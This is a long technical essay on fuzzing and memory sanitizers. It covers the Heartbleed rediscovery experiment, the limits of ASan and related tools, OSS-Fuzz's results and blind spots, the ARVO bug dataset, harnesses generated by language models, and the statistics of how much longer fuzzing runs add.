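Wheeler (2015) had speculated in an earlier essay that AFL combined with ASan could have found Heartbleed. *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015), published a year after the disclosure, describes an attempt to do this. At the time, AFL could only supply input through files, but the bug was in code that handles network messages. Böck therefore wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL, one acting as client and one as server, set up a connection by passing messages to each other in memory. The program saved each message to a file and could replace a message with a file's contents, so AFL could change the messages by changing the files.

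He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AFL's instrumentation and with ASan. The corpus was a single file containing the first message of the connection. He used a short, insecure encryption key to save time. He also switched off AFL's memory limit, because ASan reserves terabytes of address space for shadow memory, though it uses only a small part.

AFL found its first crash after about six hours. According to ASan's report, OpenSSL's function for processing heartbeats had tried to read 32,768 bytes and had read past the end of a 17,736-byte block. Böck had not given AFL a heartbeat message to start from. The report's list of function calls shows that the server processed a heartbeat while waiting for the client's opening message, so AFL's random changes had turned an opening message into a heartbeat.

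Böck at first disabled OpenSSL's own memory manager because he worried it would hide the error from ASan. This was unnecessary, since OpenSSL still called `malloc` for each new block. Kostya Serebryany, the ASan paper's lead author, told him that LLVM's fuzzer found the bug even faster.

Böck already knew about the bug, which could have biased his experiment. He acknowledged this and said he had tried to choose a set-up that somebody without this knowledge might also have chosen. Zalewski (2015), who created AFL, was not satisfied. He wrote in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* that people looking for a bug they already know about almost inevitably tune the experiment towards it subconsciously. Developers of other kinds of analysis tools had also claimed that their products would have found Heartbleed. Zalewski judged all such claims by asking whether anyone would have thought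 of running the tool in this way, on this code, before the bug was known, and if so, why nobody had.

Böck's partial explanation was that AFL was barely known before Heartbleed became public and that early versions were hard to use with ASan. The special program he wrote also mattered. He had recently found two other bugs in OpenSSL by fuzzing it with ordinary files, such as certificates, but that method could not have found Heartbleed because it never ran the connection code. Arnold (2015), replying to Zalewski, called the trick of saving messages as files clever but doubted that it would work far beyond the opening messages of a few protocols.

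The security company Codenomicon found Heartbleed with a fuzzer built specifically for TLS, though Neel Mehta of Google had found it first. Böck's experiment showed that a general-purpose fuzzer could reach the bug without any knowledge of the protocol, and that ASan made it visible. It is much weaker evidence that someone would have found the bug this way in 2012. The six hours come from a single successful set-up, and another run might take much more or less time, though a ten-minute run would probably have found nothing.

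Böck then used the same program on the latest version of OpenSSL and found no bugs. Because he had fuzzed only the start of a connection, most of the library's code remained untested.

### MemorySanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer and ThreadSanitizer

ASan checks whether a program may access a byte, but not whether the byte has been initialised. If a program allocates an array of ten numbers, sets one and then makes a decision based on another, ASan reports nothing because every access is valid. MemorySanitizer detects this kind of error. It allows the program to copy uninitialised data and reports an error only when the data affects what the program does, for example by determining which branch it takes.

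According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* documentation, the tool typically makes a program run three times slower and use twice as much memory. An optional mode traces a bad value back to the allocation it came from, but slows the program by a further 1.5 to 2 times. The harder requirement is compiling all of the program's code, including its libraries, with MemorySanitizer. If a library compiled without it fills a buffer, MemorySanitizer doesn't register the write and may wrongly report the contents as uninitialised. It avoids some of these false alarms by intercepting the most common C library functions.

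UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) covers other operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow, shifting a number by too many bits, and using a null or misaligned pointer. For example, it reports an overflow in the check `if (x + 1 > x)` when `x` already has the largest possible value. It also catches an out-of-range array index if the compiler can determine the array's size.

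UBSan is cheap, and it doesn't change how the program lays out memory, so testers often use it together with ASan. By default, though, most of its checks print a message and let the program continue, as LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* documentation explains. A fuzzer that watches only for crashes would ignore the message, so the tester has to choose the setting that stops the program. (For Rust code, a separate tool called Miri checks for undefined behaviour.)

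ThreadSanitizer looks for data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. The result can depend on which thread gets there first, so the same input may work many times and then fail. LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* documentation lists a slowdown of 5 to 15 times and memory use of 5 to 10 times the normal amount, which makes it hard to use for every run of a fuzzer.

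Clang rejects ASan in combination with ThreadSanitizer or MemorySanitizer, as a compiler test in Android's copy of Clang confirms. A tester who wants to use all three needs several versions of the program. One practical approach is to fuzz the ASan version and then run the resulting corpus through the others.

### Errors that sanitizers miss

Vintila, Zieris and Horsch (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Memory Safety Sanitizers*, tested how many memory errors ASan and other tools detect. They wrote a generator that produces 232 small C programs, each with one deliberate error. They also ran the programs without a sanitizer, because the operating system stops some bad accesses anyway and the layout of memory makes others impossible.

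| Type of error | Programs | Stopped without a sanitizer | Stopped with ASan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running continuously past either end of an object | 90 | 40% | 78% |
| Jumping directly to a distant address | 72 | 25% | 25% |
| Treating an object as a larger type | 30 | 40% | 60% |
| Using memory after its lifetime has ended | 16 | 0% | 50% |
| Freeing memory twice | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Freeing an address that `malloc` did not return | 20 | 0% | 100% |

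Averaged over the types, ASan stopped 54.25% of the spatial errors and 83.3% of the temporal ones. These figures aren't detection rates for real programs, because the generator makes one program for each combination of properties, however common or rare the combination is in practice, and an error counts as missed if any of several variants gets past the sanitizer. The table is more useful for showing which kinds of error ASan can't detect.

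One such kind is an overflow inside a single object. In the earlier example of the administrator flag, the name and the flag belong to the same object, so ASan doesn't report the overflow when an overlong name overwrites the flag. ASan doesn't put redzones between the parts of an object because that would change a layout that other code may depend on. UBSan can catch some of these errors when the program uses an array index, but not when it copies the bytes through an ordinary pointer.

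ASan also misses accesses that jump over a redzone. Serebryany and colleagues describe a program that allocates 100 bytes, then 1,000 bytes, and writes to offset 500 of the first block. The write may land inside the second block, which is valid memory. In the table, ASan does no better on such jumps than no sanitizer.

ASan's underlying problem is that it stores its information by address and doesn't record which object a pointer should refer to. PTSan, the sanitizer that Davis and colleagues built, puts an object number in the unused upper bits of each pointer and checks every access against that object's limits. On the same set of test programs, it caught all 126 spatial errors that reached from one object into another. Its average slowdown was 57.2%, and it used only 1.4% more memory. But it can give separate numbers to only about 65,000 objects at a time, and 7 of the 17 SPEC programs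 needed more. It also missed all 42 errors inside a single object, and Davis and colleagues have not yet tested how well it finds unknown bugs in real software.

ASan can also miss errors once a freed block leaves the quarantine. If a program frees one megabyte and then allocates and frees 256 megabytes, the first block is pushed out of the queue, and the next one-megabyte allocation may reuse it. ASan then accepts accesses through an old pointer to that block because the memory is valid again. The test programs deliberately create this situation by requesting memory at the old address, which is why ASan stopped only half of the errors in that row. In ordinary programs, the quarantine delays reuse long enough for ASan to catch many errors, as the 210 reports from Chromium show.

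A smaller gap comes from the check itself. If a program reads four bytes starting at offset 6 of an eight-byte object, the last two bytes are out of bounds. But the check reads only the shadow byte for the first word, which is 0, and allows the read. Serebryany and colleagues did not fix this because every solution they had found would slow down ordinary accesses. Vintila and colleagues found that ASan still had the gap twelve years later.

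ASan can also check only code that is compiled with it. It intercepts common library functions, but it can miss an error deep inside a library that the developer hasn't recompiled. The compiler inserts the checks after optimising the program, so ASan can't detect an invalid access that the optimiser removed. The error could return if the program is compiled with different settings.

These checks apply only to what the program does on a particular input. In the earlier example with the 65,000-byte grid, ASan would report the out-of-bounds write immediately if both input bytes were 255, but it does not help the fuzzer find that pair.

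Memory checks cannot detect logic errors. A login function can accept every password without making an invalid memory access. A bad repair can also pass these checks. If `greet` were changed to copy none of the name into its buffer, that buffer would never overflow, and ASan would accept the function on every input even though the greeting would lack the name. To catch this, a tester needs an oracle that checks the output.

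## What years of continuous fuzzing in OSS-Fuzz find and miss

Böck fuzzed one version of OpenSSL, long after the bug had become famous. Open-source libraries change almost daily, and most of their developers lack the time and machines to fuzz each new version. Google has done this for them for free since 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. According to Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) report in *Raise or Check?* that 1,320 projects were enrolled as of August 2025.

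### From a harness to a bug report

Developers who enrol a project supply the harnesses, which Google calls fuzz targets, and instructions for building the code. The service then repeats these steps for as long as the project stays enrolled:

1. OSS-Fuzz downloads the latest source code, by default once a day, and builds it with sanitizers for libFuzzer, AFL++ or Honggfuzz.
2. ClusterFuzz runs the harnesses.
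3. When a run fails, ClusterFuzz checks whether the crash duplicates a known one, and shortens the input as far as it can while keeping the crash.
4. It searches the project's history for the change that introduced the bug.
5. It files a report and notifies the project's developers.
6. It runs the saved input on new versions of the program, and closes the report when the input no longer causes a crash.

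The search in step 4 repeatedly halves the range of changes that could have introduced the bug. Suppose one version handles the input correctly and a version 1,000 changes later crashes on it. ClusterFuzz builds the version halfway between them and runs the input. If that version crashes, a change in the first half introduced the bug; otherwise, a change in the second half did. About ten such tests narrow 1,000 changes down to one, though reports often give a range because ClusterFuzz can't test every version. The report stays private until ClusterFuzz has confirmed a fix or 90 days have passed.

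Google's engineers described this life cycle in the slides for *ClusterFuzz*, a 2019 Black Hat talk. At the time, the system ran 5,000 fuzzers on 25,000 processor cores, and the only manual steps were writing harnesses and fixing bugs.

Developers usually fix bugs soon after OSS-Fuzz detects them. In a study cited by Kato and colleagues, the median time from detection to fix was about two days, but the median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 324 days, so most of the delay came before detection. Ding and Le Goues reported faster detection in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. They analysed 23,907 bugs in 316 projects and found that OSS-Fuzz caught most regressions, meaning bugs that a change introduces into working code, within a week.

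Old bugs may explain part of the difference. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. Many bugs were already in the code when a project enrolled, and OSS-Fuzz found bugs at the highest rate early on. Coverage kept rising as sessions accumulated. OSS-Fuzz was also more likely to find a bug when coverage had just risen or fallen, probably because either change can be a sign of new code.

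### ARVO, a collection of bugs that still crash

A report in OSS-Fuzz's archive is of limited use to researchers if they can't reproduce the crash, and reproducing it is hard after a few years. The old source code usually survives, but building it also requires the right versions of the compiler and every library it depends on, and some of the old download addresses no longer work.

*ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that overcomes most of these problems. The ARVO dataset, built with this system, contains 6,138 vulnerabilities from 311 C and C++ projects. Each entry includes the crashing input, the developers' patch, and vulnerable and fixed versions that anyone can rebuild.

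OSS-Fuzz's tool for reproducing old bugs restored the main project to the right version but used the latest versions of its dependencies. ImageMagick, a program for editing images, relies on 15 components whose interfaces change often, so a build that mixes old and new versions will probably fail. ARVO restores the dependencies too. On a random sample of 100 vulnerabilities, ARVO reproduced 81 and OSS-Fuzz's tool reproduced 37. Of the 24 that involved five or more components, ARVO reproduced 21 and OSS-Fuzz's tool reproduced none. OSS-Fuzz has since incorporated ARVO's method.

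Identifying the fix takes a second search, because OSS-Fuzz normally checks for fixes only once a day. In one ImageMagick case, the version that passed the check differed from the one before it only by an edit to the change log. The real fix was among 14 changes to 83 files. ARVO builds versions from such a range and runs the crashing input on them until it finds the first one that doesn't crash.

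Mei and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and estimated that ARVO identifies the right fix 89.4% of the time. Most of its errors occur when a change, such as one to the harness or compiler settings, keeps the input from reaching the faulty code, which stops the crash without fixing the bug.

OSS-Fuzz's own check also has this weakness. Of the 10,440 records that Mei and colleagues examined, 1,519 were wrong. Some crashes didn't recur reliably, and others stopped occurring at a different time from the one recorded. More than 300 bugs marked as fixed still crashed the latest version of the program. In one case, OSS-Fuzz recorded an edit to a README file as the fix for a heap overflow. The developers fixed the overflow almost two years later. Until then, the public record listed it as fixed and included the crashing input.

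With ARVO, a tester can check generated code against real bugs by replacing the developers' fix with an AI model's code, rebuilding the program and running the crashing input. Meta's AutoPatchBench and other evaluations of generated code take their bugs from ARVO. CyberGym, a benchmark for AI systems that look for vulnerabilities, also uses ARVO. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

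The kinds of fixes in the dataset affect what these tests can measure. Most fixes are small, with a median of six lines added and two removed, and 63% change a single file. But only about 54% change a function that appears in the sanitizer's list of calls leading to the crash. In the rest, the developers repaired code that the sanitizer's report did not point to directly.

About a quarter of the records (1,550) are duplicates, meaning that one change fixed several of them. Mei and colleagues kept these on purpose, because several inputs that reach the same bug by different routes test a patch more strictly than one input can. ARVO contains almost no logic errors, because it includes a bug only if a saved input makes the program crash. It also leaves out bugs that depend on the timing between threads. ARVO doesn't check that the crash it reproduces has the same type as the original, so a few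 records may contain a different bug from the one reported.

### Code that the fuzzer never ran

GStreamer is the library that plays audio and video on many Linux desktops. Ubuntu also uses it to make thumbnails, so opening a folder can be enough to expose it to a malicious file. GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024.

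GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains GStreamer's surviving bugs mostly by low coverage. GStreamer had two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. However long the fuzzer ran, it could not have found bugs in the code those harnesses didn't reach. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

Better harnesses alone might not have been enough. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* explains that an MP4 video consists of nested "boxes", each of which begins with its size in bytes. If a fuzzer inserts four bytes into a box inside two others, it must also increase all three sizes by four to keep the file consistent, and random changes will almost never do that. Real videos are also a poor starting corpus because their large size makes fuzzing slow.

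The researcher therefore wrote a program that makes tiny MP4 files from nothing. It draws a random tree of boxes, gives each box a type and some filler data, and then calculates the sizes from the innermost boxes outwards. The filler leaves the fuzzer room to change a box's contents without changing its size. With a corpus of about four million such files, and the same approach for the MKV format, the researcher found flaws that fuzzing had missed until then. The work covered only two of GStreamer's sets of plugins. More bugs have turned up since, and Solar Designer (2026), in *10+ CVEs in GStreamer*, announced another batch in March 2026. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)

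Poppler, which displays PDF files, seemed much better tested, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But Evince, the document viewer that used Poppler on Ubuntu, also relied on DjVuLibre, a library for a format that few people still use. The OSS-Fuzz build did not include it. The GitHub researcher found a flaw in DjVuLibre that let an attacker take over the computer of anyone who opened a malicious document. Millions of machines had the library because Ubuntu installed it by default.

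Outsiders were still reporting vulnerabilities in Exiv2, which reads and writes image metadata, after it had spent more than three years in OSS-Fuzz. The neglected part was the code that writes metadata. Security researchers usually concentrate on code that reads files, since that is the obvious place for an attacker to supply bad data, but a website that converts uploaded pictures also runs the writing code on untrusted data.

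GitHub's researcher blames some of this on false confidence. Developers enrol a project, assume Google is now protecting it, and stop paying attention, even if the build has broken and OSS-Fuzz isn't testing the project. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds failed.

A harness can also become less useful while it still compiles, for example when the program gains features that the harness doesn't call. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) found that many harnesses still kept finding bugs for a surprisingly long time. Those that developers actively maintained reached more code and found more bugs. The researchers also added monitoring to OSS-Fuzz so that developers can see when a harness is becoming less effective.

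### The libwebp flaw

In September 2023, Google released an urgent fix for a heap overflow that attackers were already exploiting in libwebp, the library that decodes WebP images in Chrome and many other programs. OSS-Fuzz had harnesses for libwebp, and they covered the faulty code extensively.

In *The WebP 0day*, published by Isosceles, Ben Hawkes explained the flaw. WebP's lossless mode uses Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common values and longer codes to rare ones. The image file describes the codes, and the decoder uses the descriptions to build five lookup tables, one after another, in a single buffer. The developers had correctly calculated the most space that valid tables could need, but the decoder wrote each table before it had finished checking that the description was valid. If four valid tables were as large as possible and the fifth was invalid in a very specific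 way, the decoder wrote past the end of the buffer. Almost any other mistake in the descriptions made it reject the image harmlessly.

SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* tests whether a fuzzer could have found this bug. The lead developer of AFL++ made the search much easier by instrumenting only functions on the path to the bug. He ran many copies of AFL++ with different settings, including comparison logging and comparison splitting, but had no crash after three days. When he added a file that already contained two-thirds of the necessary tables, AFL++ still needed about 40 hours to find the bug.

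The fuzzer had to get about 20 bytes right without any sign that it was getting closer. Coverage didn't help because the program took no special path as the buffer filled up, and the logged comparisons didn't contain the values either. Twenty bytes have 2¹⁶⁰ possible combinations, compared with 2³² for the four-byte signature of an ELF file. Hawkes found that many different images trigger the overflow, but they are still a tiny share of the possibilities.

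The first version of the SRLabs article reported the opposite, that AFL++ had found the flaw. The starting corpus turned out to contain a partly prepared file, included by accident. Zalewski had warned of this kind of problem after the Heartbleed experiment, though he was thinking of subconscious tuning.

The existing harnesses could trigger the flaw. Two of libwebp's seven crashed as soon as they received a suitable image, and a developer in Mozilla's bug thread, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, said the same of Firefox's own harness. After the fix, Google released a new harness for the Huffman code, which Hawkes ran for a while without finding the bug. He contrasts this with an earlier flaw in the font library FreeType, which he believes fuzzing would have found if somebody had updated the harnesses. He suspects that whoever discovered the WebP flaw did so by reading the code.

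SRLabs does have other criticisms of OSS-Fuzz. The service runs each fuzzer for only a few hours at a time, and when the program is slow, much of that time goes on preparation. It then uses libFuzzer to merge the results. Because libFuzzer detects fewer kinds of new behaviour than AFL++, the merge discards 10–20% of the coverage that AFL++ gained. OSS-Fuzz probably misses some bugs because of these faults, but fixing them would not have exposed this one.

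Fuzzers can't find some other bugs because they need short runs and small files. GitHub's researcher mentions an overflow in the library libxml2 that requires an input of more than two gigabytes, while AFL's limit is about one megabyte. Another flaw, in Poppler, appears only after a counter wraps around to zero, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, and fuzzers typically abandon a run in well under a second.

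### Harnesses written by language models

Missing harnesses are the easier problem, because somebody can write them. In August 2023, Google said that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of a project's code on average and that its engineers had begun using a language model to write more harnesses. The Fuzz Introspector tool picked out promising code that the existing harnesses barely covered. The model received that code with some information about the project and wrote a harness. If the harness didn't compile, the model got the error messages and tried again. Once a harness compiled, the system ran it and measured the change in coverage.

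At first none of the new harnesses compiled, but after engineers improved the prompts, projects gained between 1.5% and 31% in coverage. For example, line coverage of tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that achieving the same result by hand would have taken at least a day, and that doing so for every project in OSS-Fuzz would have taken several years. One new harness also rediscovered a known vulnerability in a part of OpenSSL that OSS-Fuzz hadn't previously covered.

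By November 2024, Google had extended coverage by more than 370,000 lines across 272 projects. The model could now also run its harness, correct obvious mistakes and help find the cause of a crash. The new harnesses had found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades, and Google thought the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

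Another of the 26 was in cJSON, a library for the JSON data format, in a function that already had a human-written harness. A line of code can be safe under one combination of settings and unsafe under another, so a second harness that calls the function differently can still find a flaw.

Still, 26 is small beside the 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found by then. A June 2026 copy of the public list in Google's *oss-fuzz-gen*, the project that generates the harnesses, contains only 30 bugs, though the list may be incomplete. The harnesses are also generated code, and a faulty one can cause a false alarm by crashing by itself or misusing the library. People make these mistakes too. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) lists faults in harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already using.

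Finding more bugs also makes more work for the people who fix them, many of whom are volunteers. In *fuzzer and security issues*, an August 2025 post to the mailing list of the video library FFmpeg, the developer Michael counted 17 open security flaws from OSS-Fuzz and said the constant stream of them was one reason for a late release.

Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, announced in July that OSS-Fuzz would pass memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that looks for the cause and writes a patch. They also defended ordinary fuzzing, arguing that AI agents that scan code raise many false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously, while OSS-Fuzz reports almost no false alarms. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, gives another reason to keep fuzzing: AI review and fuzzing catch partly different bugs, even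 in heavily fuzzed code.

Before anyone proposes a CodeMender patch to a project, the system checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. During the trial phase, a Google engineer also reviews each patch.

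## How much a longer fuzzing run adds

OSS-Fuzz can fuzz the same library every day for years. Meta's AutoPatchBench, which has many AI-written patches to check, fuzzes each one for ten minutes. How much this limit matters depends mainly on how rare the flaw-triggering inputs are.

### Ten minutes and 24 hours

Suppose that a program executes 1,000 inputs per second and that one in ten million of the fuzzer's inputs triggers a certain flaw. The fuzzer tries 600,000 inputs in ten minutes and 86.4 million in 24 hours. Call the chance that a single input triggers the flaw *p*, so each input misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If the inputs are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is:

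```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

With *p* at one in ten million, this comes to about 6% for ten minutes and 99.98% for 24 hours. The same formula gives the chances for other flaws:

| Inputs that trigger the flaw | Found in 10 minutes | Found in 24 hours | Found in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 45% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
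| 1 in 100 million | 0.6% | 58% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.06% | 8% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.006% | 0.9% | 58% |

Fuzzing for a day instead of ten minutes greatly raises the chance of finding the flaws in the middle of the table. It adds almost nothing for the most common flaw, which ten minutes would nearly always find, and little for the rarest. Speed matters as much as time, so if AddressSanitizer halves the program's speed, the chance of finding the one-in-ten-million flaw in ten minutes falls to 3%.

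### What a clean run rules out

In practice, nobody knows *p* in advance. A tester has a clean run, meaning one that found no failure, and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual approach is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the one for which that chance is exactly 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
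p ≈ 3/n
```

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after *n* independent executions without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5% of runs of *n* executions would finish without a failure.

A clean ten-minute run at 1,000 executions per second puts the limit at one failure in 200,000 inputs. A clean day-long run lowers it to one in 28.8 million. To rule out the one-in-ten-million flaw, the tester needs 30 million clean executions, which take 8 hours and 20 minutes at that speed.

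A clean run rules out only flaws that the same fuzzer would find, on average, in less than a third of the run's length. For a full day, that limit is one triggering input in 28.8 million, or about one every eight hours on average at the same speed. The limit also applies only to the inputs that this fuzzer produces, so it doesn't cover a malicious file that someone builds by hand after reading the code, as Hawkes suspects happened with libwebp.

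### The exponential cost of new bugs

A large program may have many flaws, some far rarer than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of finds grows with computing power, using three sets of programs:

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, each with a known vulnerability | libFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
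| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours, or 90 days for libxml2 | 10 |

The experiments used more than four years of processor time. For the OSS-Fuzz programs, Böhme and Falk deleted the projects' own starting corpora, because many were so thorough that libFuzzer soon stopped finding anything new.

The researchers simulated extra machines by rescaling time. If one machine found a bug after 64 minutes, they assumed that 64 machines would have found it after one minute. This treats the machines as a single fuzzer that produces inputs 64 times as fast, with every useful input immediately available to all of them. Real machines would do worse. In a small additional experiment, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share useful inputs were not much better than 32 fuzzers without coverage guidance.

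One of the two main findings is that extra machines find the same bugs again in much less time. On the Fuzzer Test Suite, 512 machines needed less than a minute to expose as many vulnerabilities as one machine had in 5 hours and 40 minutes. This speedup follows directly from how Böhme and Falk simulated the machines, so their data don't really test it.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so finding new bugs at a steady rate required exponentially more machines. For the Fuzzer Test Suite, a straight line through the number of vulnerabilities found per doubling explained 97–99% of the variation. Coverage grew in much the same way. Because the simulation treats machines and time as interchangeable, extending a run from one day to two adds about as much as extending it from one hour to two. Shirai and colleagues cite a separate seven-day experiment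 in which coverage also grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

AFL's results were less regular. On three of the six programs, each doubling of the machines added fewer inputs to the corpus than the last. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Coverage growth on libxml2, however, unexpectedly sped up. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two phases, each with its own steady gain per doubling. So a fuzzer's recent progress is an imperfect guide to what it will find later.

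The table of chances above shows why finding more flaws takes exponentially more fuzzing time. Suppose a program contains one flaw from each row. Adding up each column gives the expected number of flaws found, which is 1.5 after ten minutes, 3.7 after a day and 5.6 after 100 days. Each tenfold increase in time therefore adds about one flaw. The chance of finding any single flaw stays near zero for a long time, then climbs to nearly one once the fuzzer has tried enough inputs. When each flaw is ten times rarer than the last, it takes about ten times as long to reach that point.

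Böhme and Falk give essentially this explanation and support it with a simulation of up to 1,000 flaws of widely varying rarity. Their mathematics covers only fuzzers without coverage guidance, though the measured curves look similar. The rule also fails if only one flaw is left or if all the flaws are equally rare. With one flaw left, doubling the time nearly doubles the chance of finding it, until discovery becomes likely. Testing one small patch may be closer to this case than testing a whole library, so extra time may help more.

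Attackers, like defenders, need exponentially more machines to keep finding new bugs in the same amount of time. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding bugs, and that Google finds and fixes five more by using 100 times as many machines for a month. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 100 times as many machines again to find another five in a month.

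Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk mostly concluded that better fuzzers help more than extra machines. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that better mutations and feedback can make a bug orders of magnitude easier to find. In the extreme case of the four-byte ELF signature, comparison splitting saves as much time as about a million extra machines would. Another researcher, Henk Poley, concluded that fuzzing everything a little is a good way to find the easy bugs. Böhme and Falk agree that most vulnerabilities in a program nobody has fuzzed take relatively few resources to find. That is a good reason to fuzz new generated code even briefly, but a brief run will miss most of the rare flaws.

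### How much runs differ

The curves above are averages, and a single run can be far from them because the fuzzer chooses its changes at random. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast for 24 hours at a time on five programs, generally with at least 30 runs for each set-up. On `nm`, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Comparing only those two runs would have made AFL look better, but the medians of 30 runs were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

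Results also changed during a run. On `gif2png`, an image converter, the median number of crashing inputs found by AFL was zero after 13 hours and 40 after 20 hours. In another experiment, on `nm` with three sample files as the corpus, no AFL run had found a crash after six hours, while AFLFast had a median of four. By 24 hours AFL was ahead, 14 to 8. The differences at six and 24 hours were both statistically significant, so which fuzzer looked better depended on when the runs were stopped.

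The starting corpus had an even larger effect in some cases:

| Program and fuzzer | Median crashing inputs, starting from an empty file | Median crashing inputs, starting from one valid file |
|---|---|---|
| `nm`, AFL | 448 | 23 |
| `nm`, AFLFast | 1,239 | 24 |
| FFmpeg, AFL | 382.5 | 102 |
| FFmpeg, AFL without coverage guidance | 0 | 5,000 |

A valid file made the guided fuzzers find fewer crashes here, even though it normally helps a fuzzer get past a program's first checks. AFL without coverage guidance depended completely on the valid file.

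These figures count crashing inputs that AFL classified as distinct, which can hugely exaggerate the number of bugs, as the nine patches for cxxfilt showed. But the number of bugs also varies from run to run. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) reports 20 separate 23-hour runs of AFL++ on Poppler, with crashes grouped by signature. The runs found between one and 13 distinct bug signatures each.

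Klees and colleagues also reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in the experiments of every one. In 17 of them, the researchers didn't say how many times they had run each fuzzer, so they probably ran it once. Klees and colleagues recommend many runs per fuzzer, a statistical test of the difference between fuzzers, several starting corpora, and runs of at least 24 hours with a plot of results over time. They also advise counting known bugs wherever possible. The problems have persisted. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) describes attempts to reproduce published results that could not fully support the original claims.

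The 24-hour minimum is advice for comparing fuzzers, and a program can be unsafe even if a day of fuzzing finds nothing. The variation between runs also matters to anyone who tests a program, because one clean run may have missed a flaw by chance.

### Estimating the chance of something new

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing failed. A fuzzer also records what the program did on each input, and Böhme's *STADS* (2018) uses these records by treating fuzzing as a wildlife survey. Each input is like an animal an ecologist catches, and each kind of program behaviour, such as taking a particular branch, is like a species. Ecologists often need to estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a species they haven't seen.

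They can do this with the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The formula is very simple:

```
chance that the next input shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / inputs run
```

This works because any of the inputs could have come last. The last input shows something new only if no other input has shown the same behaviour. If each input shows one behaviour, the share of such inputs is exactly the number of behaviours seen once divided by the number of inputs. All the inputs come from the same source, so this share is also a good estimate of the chance that the next input will show something new. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate is accurate however common or rare the different behaviours are.

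For example, if a fuzzer has run 600,000 inputs and 30 behaviours have appeared exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of showing a new behaviour. At 1,000 executions per second, the fuzzer would find one about every 20 seconds, so it would be too early to stop.

The residual risk is the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. If triggering a new bug counts as a new behaviour, the residual risk can't be higher than the chance of seeing a new behaviour. In a clean run, however, the fuzzer has only coverage to count. In the earlier example with the 65,000-byte grid, the fuzzer has seen no behaviour only once after two inputs, so the formula gives a chance of zero even though the bug is still there. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, avoid a zero by never letting the number of behaviours seen only once fall below one. The lowest possible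 estimate is then 1/*n*, a third of the limit from the rule of three.

Lee and Böhme also fix a more common problem. One execution usually covers many pieces of code, so a single unusual input can add hundreds of behaviours that the fuzzer has seen only once. In their illustration, the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of such behaviours rises from 4 to 1,021. This raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that triggered at least one behaviour no other input did. Only three of the 100 inputs did so, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

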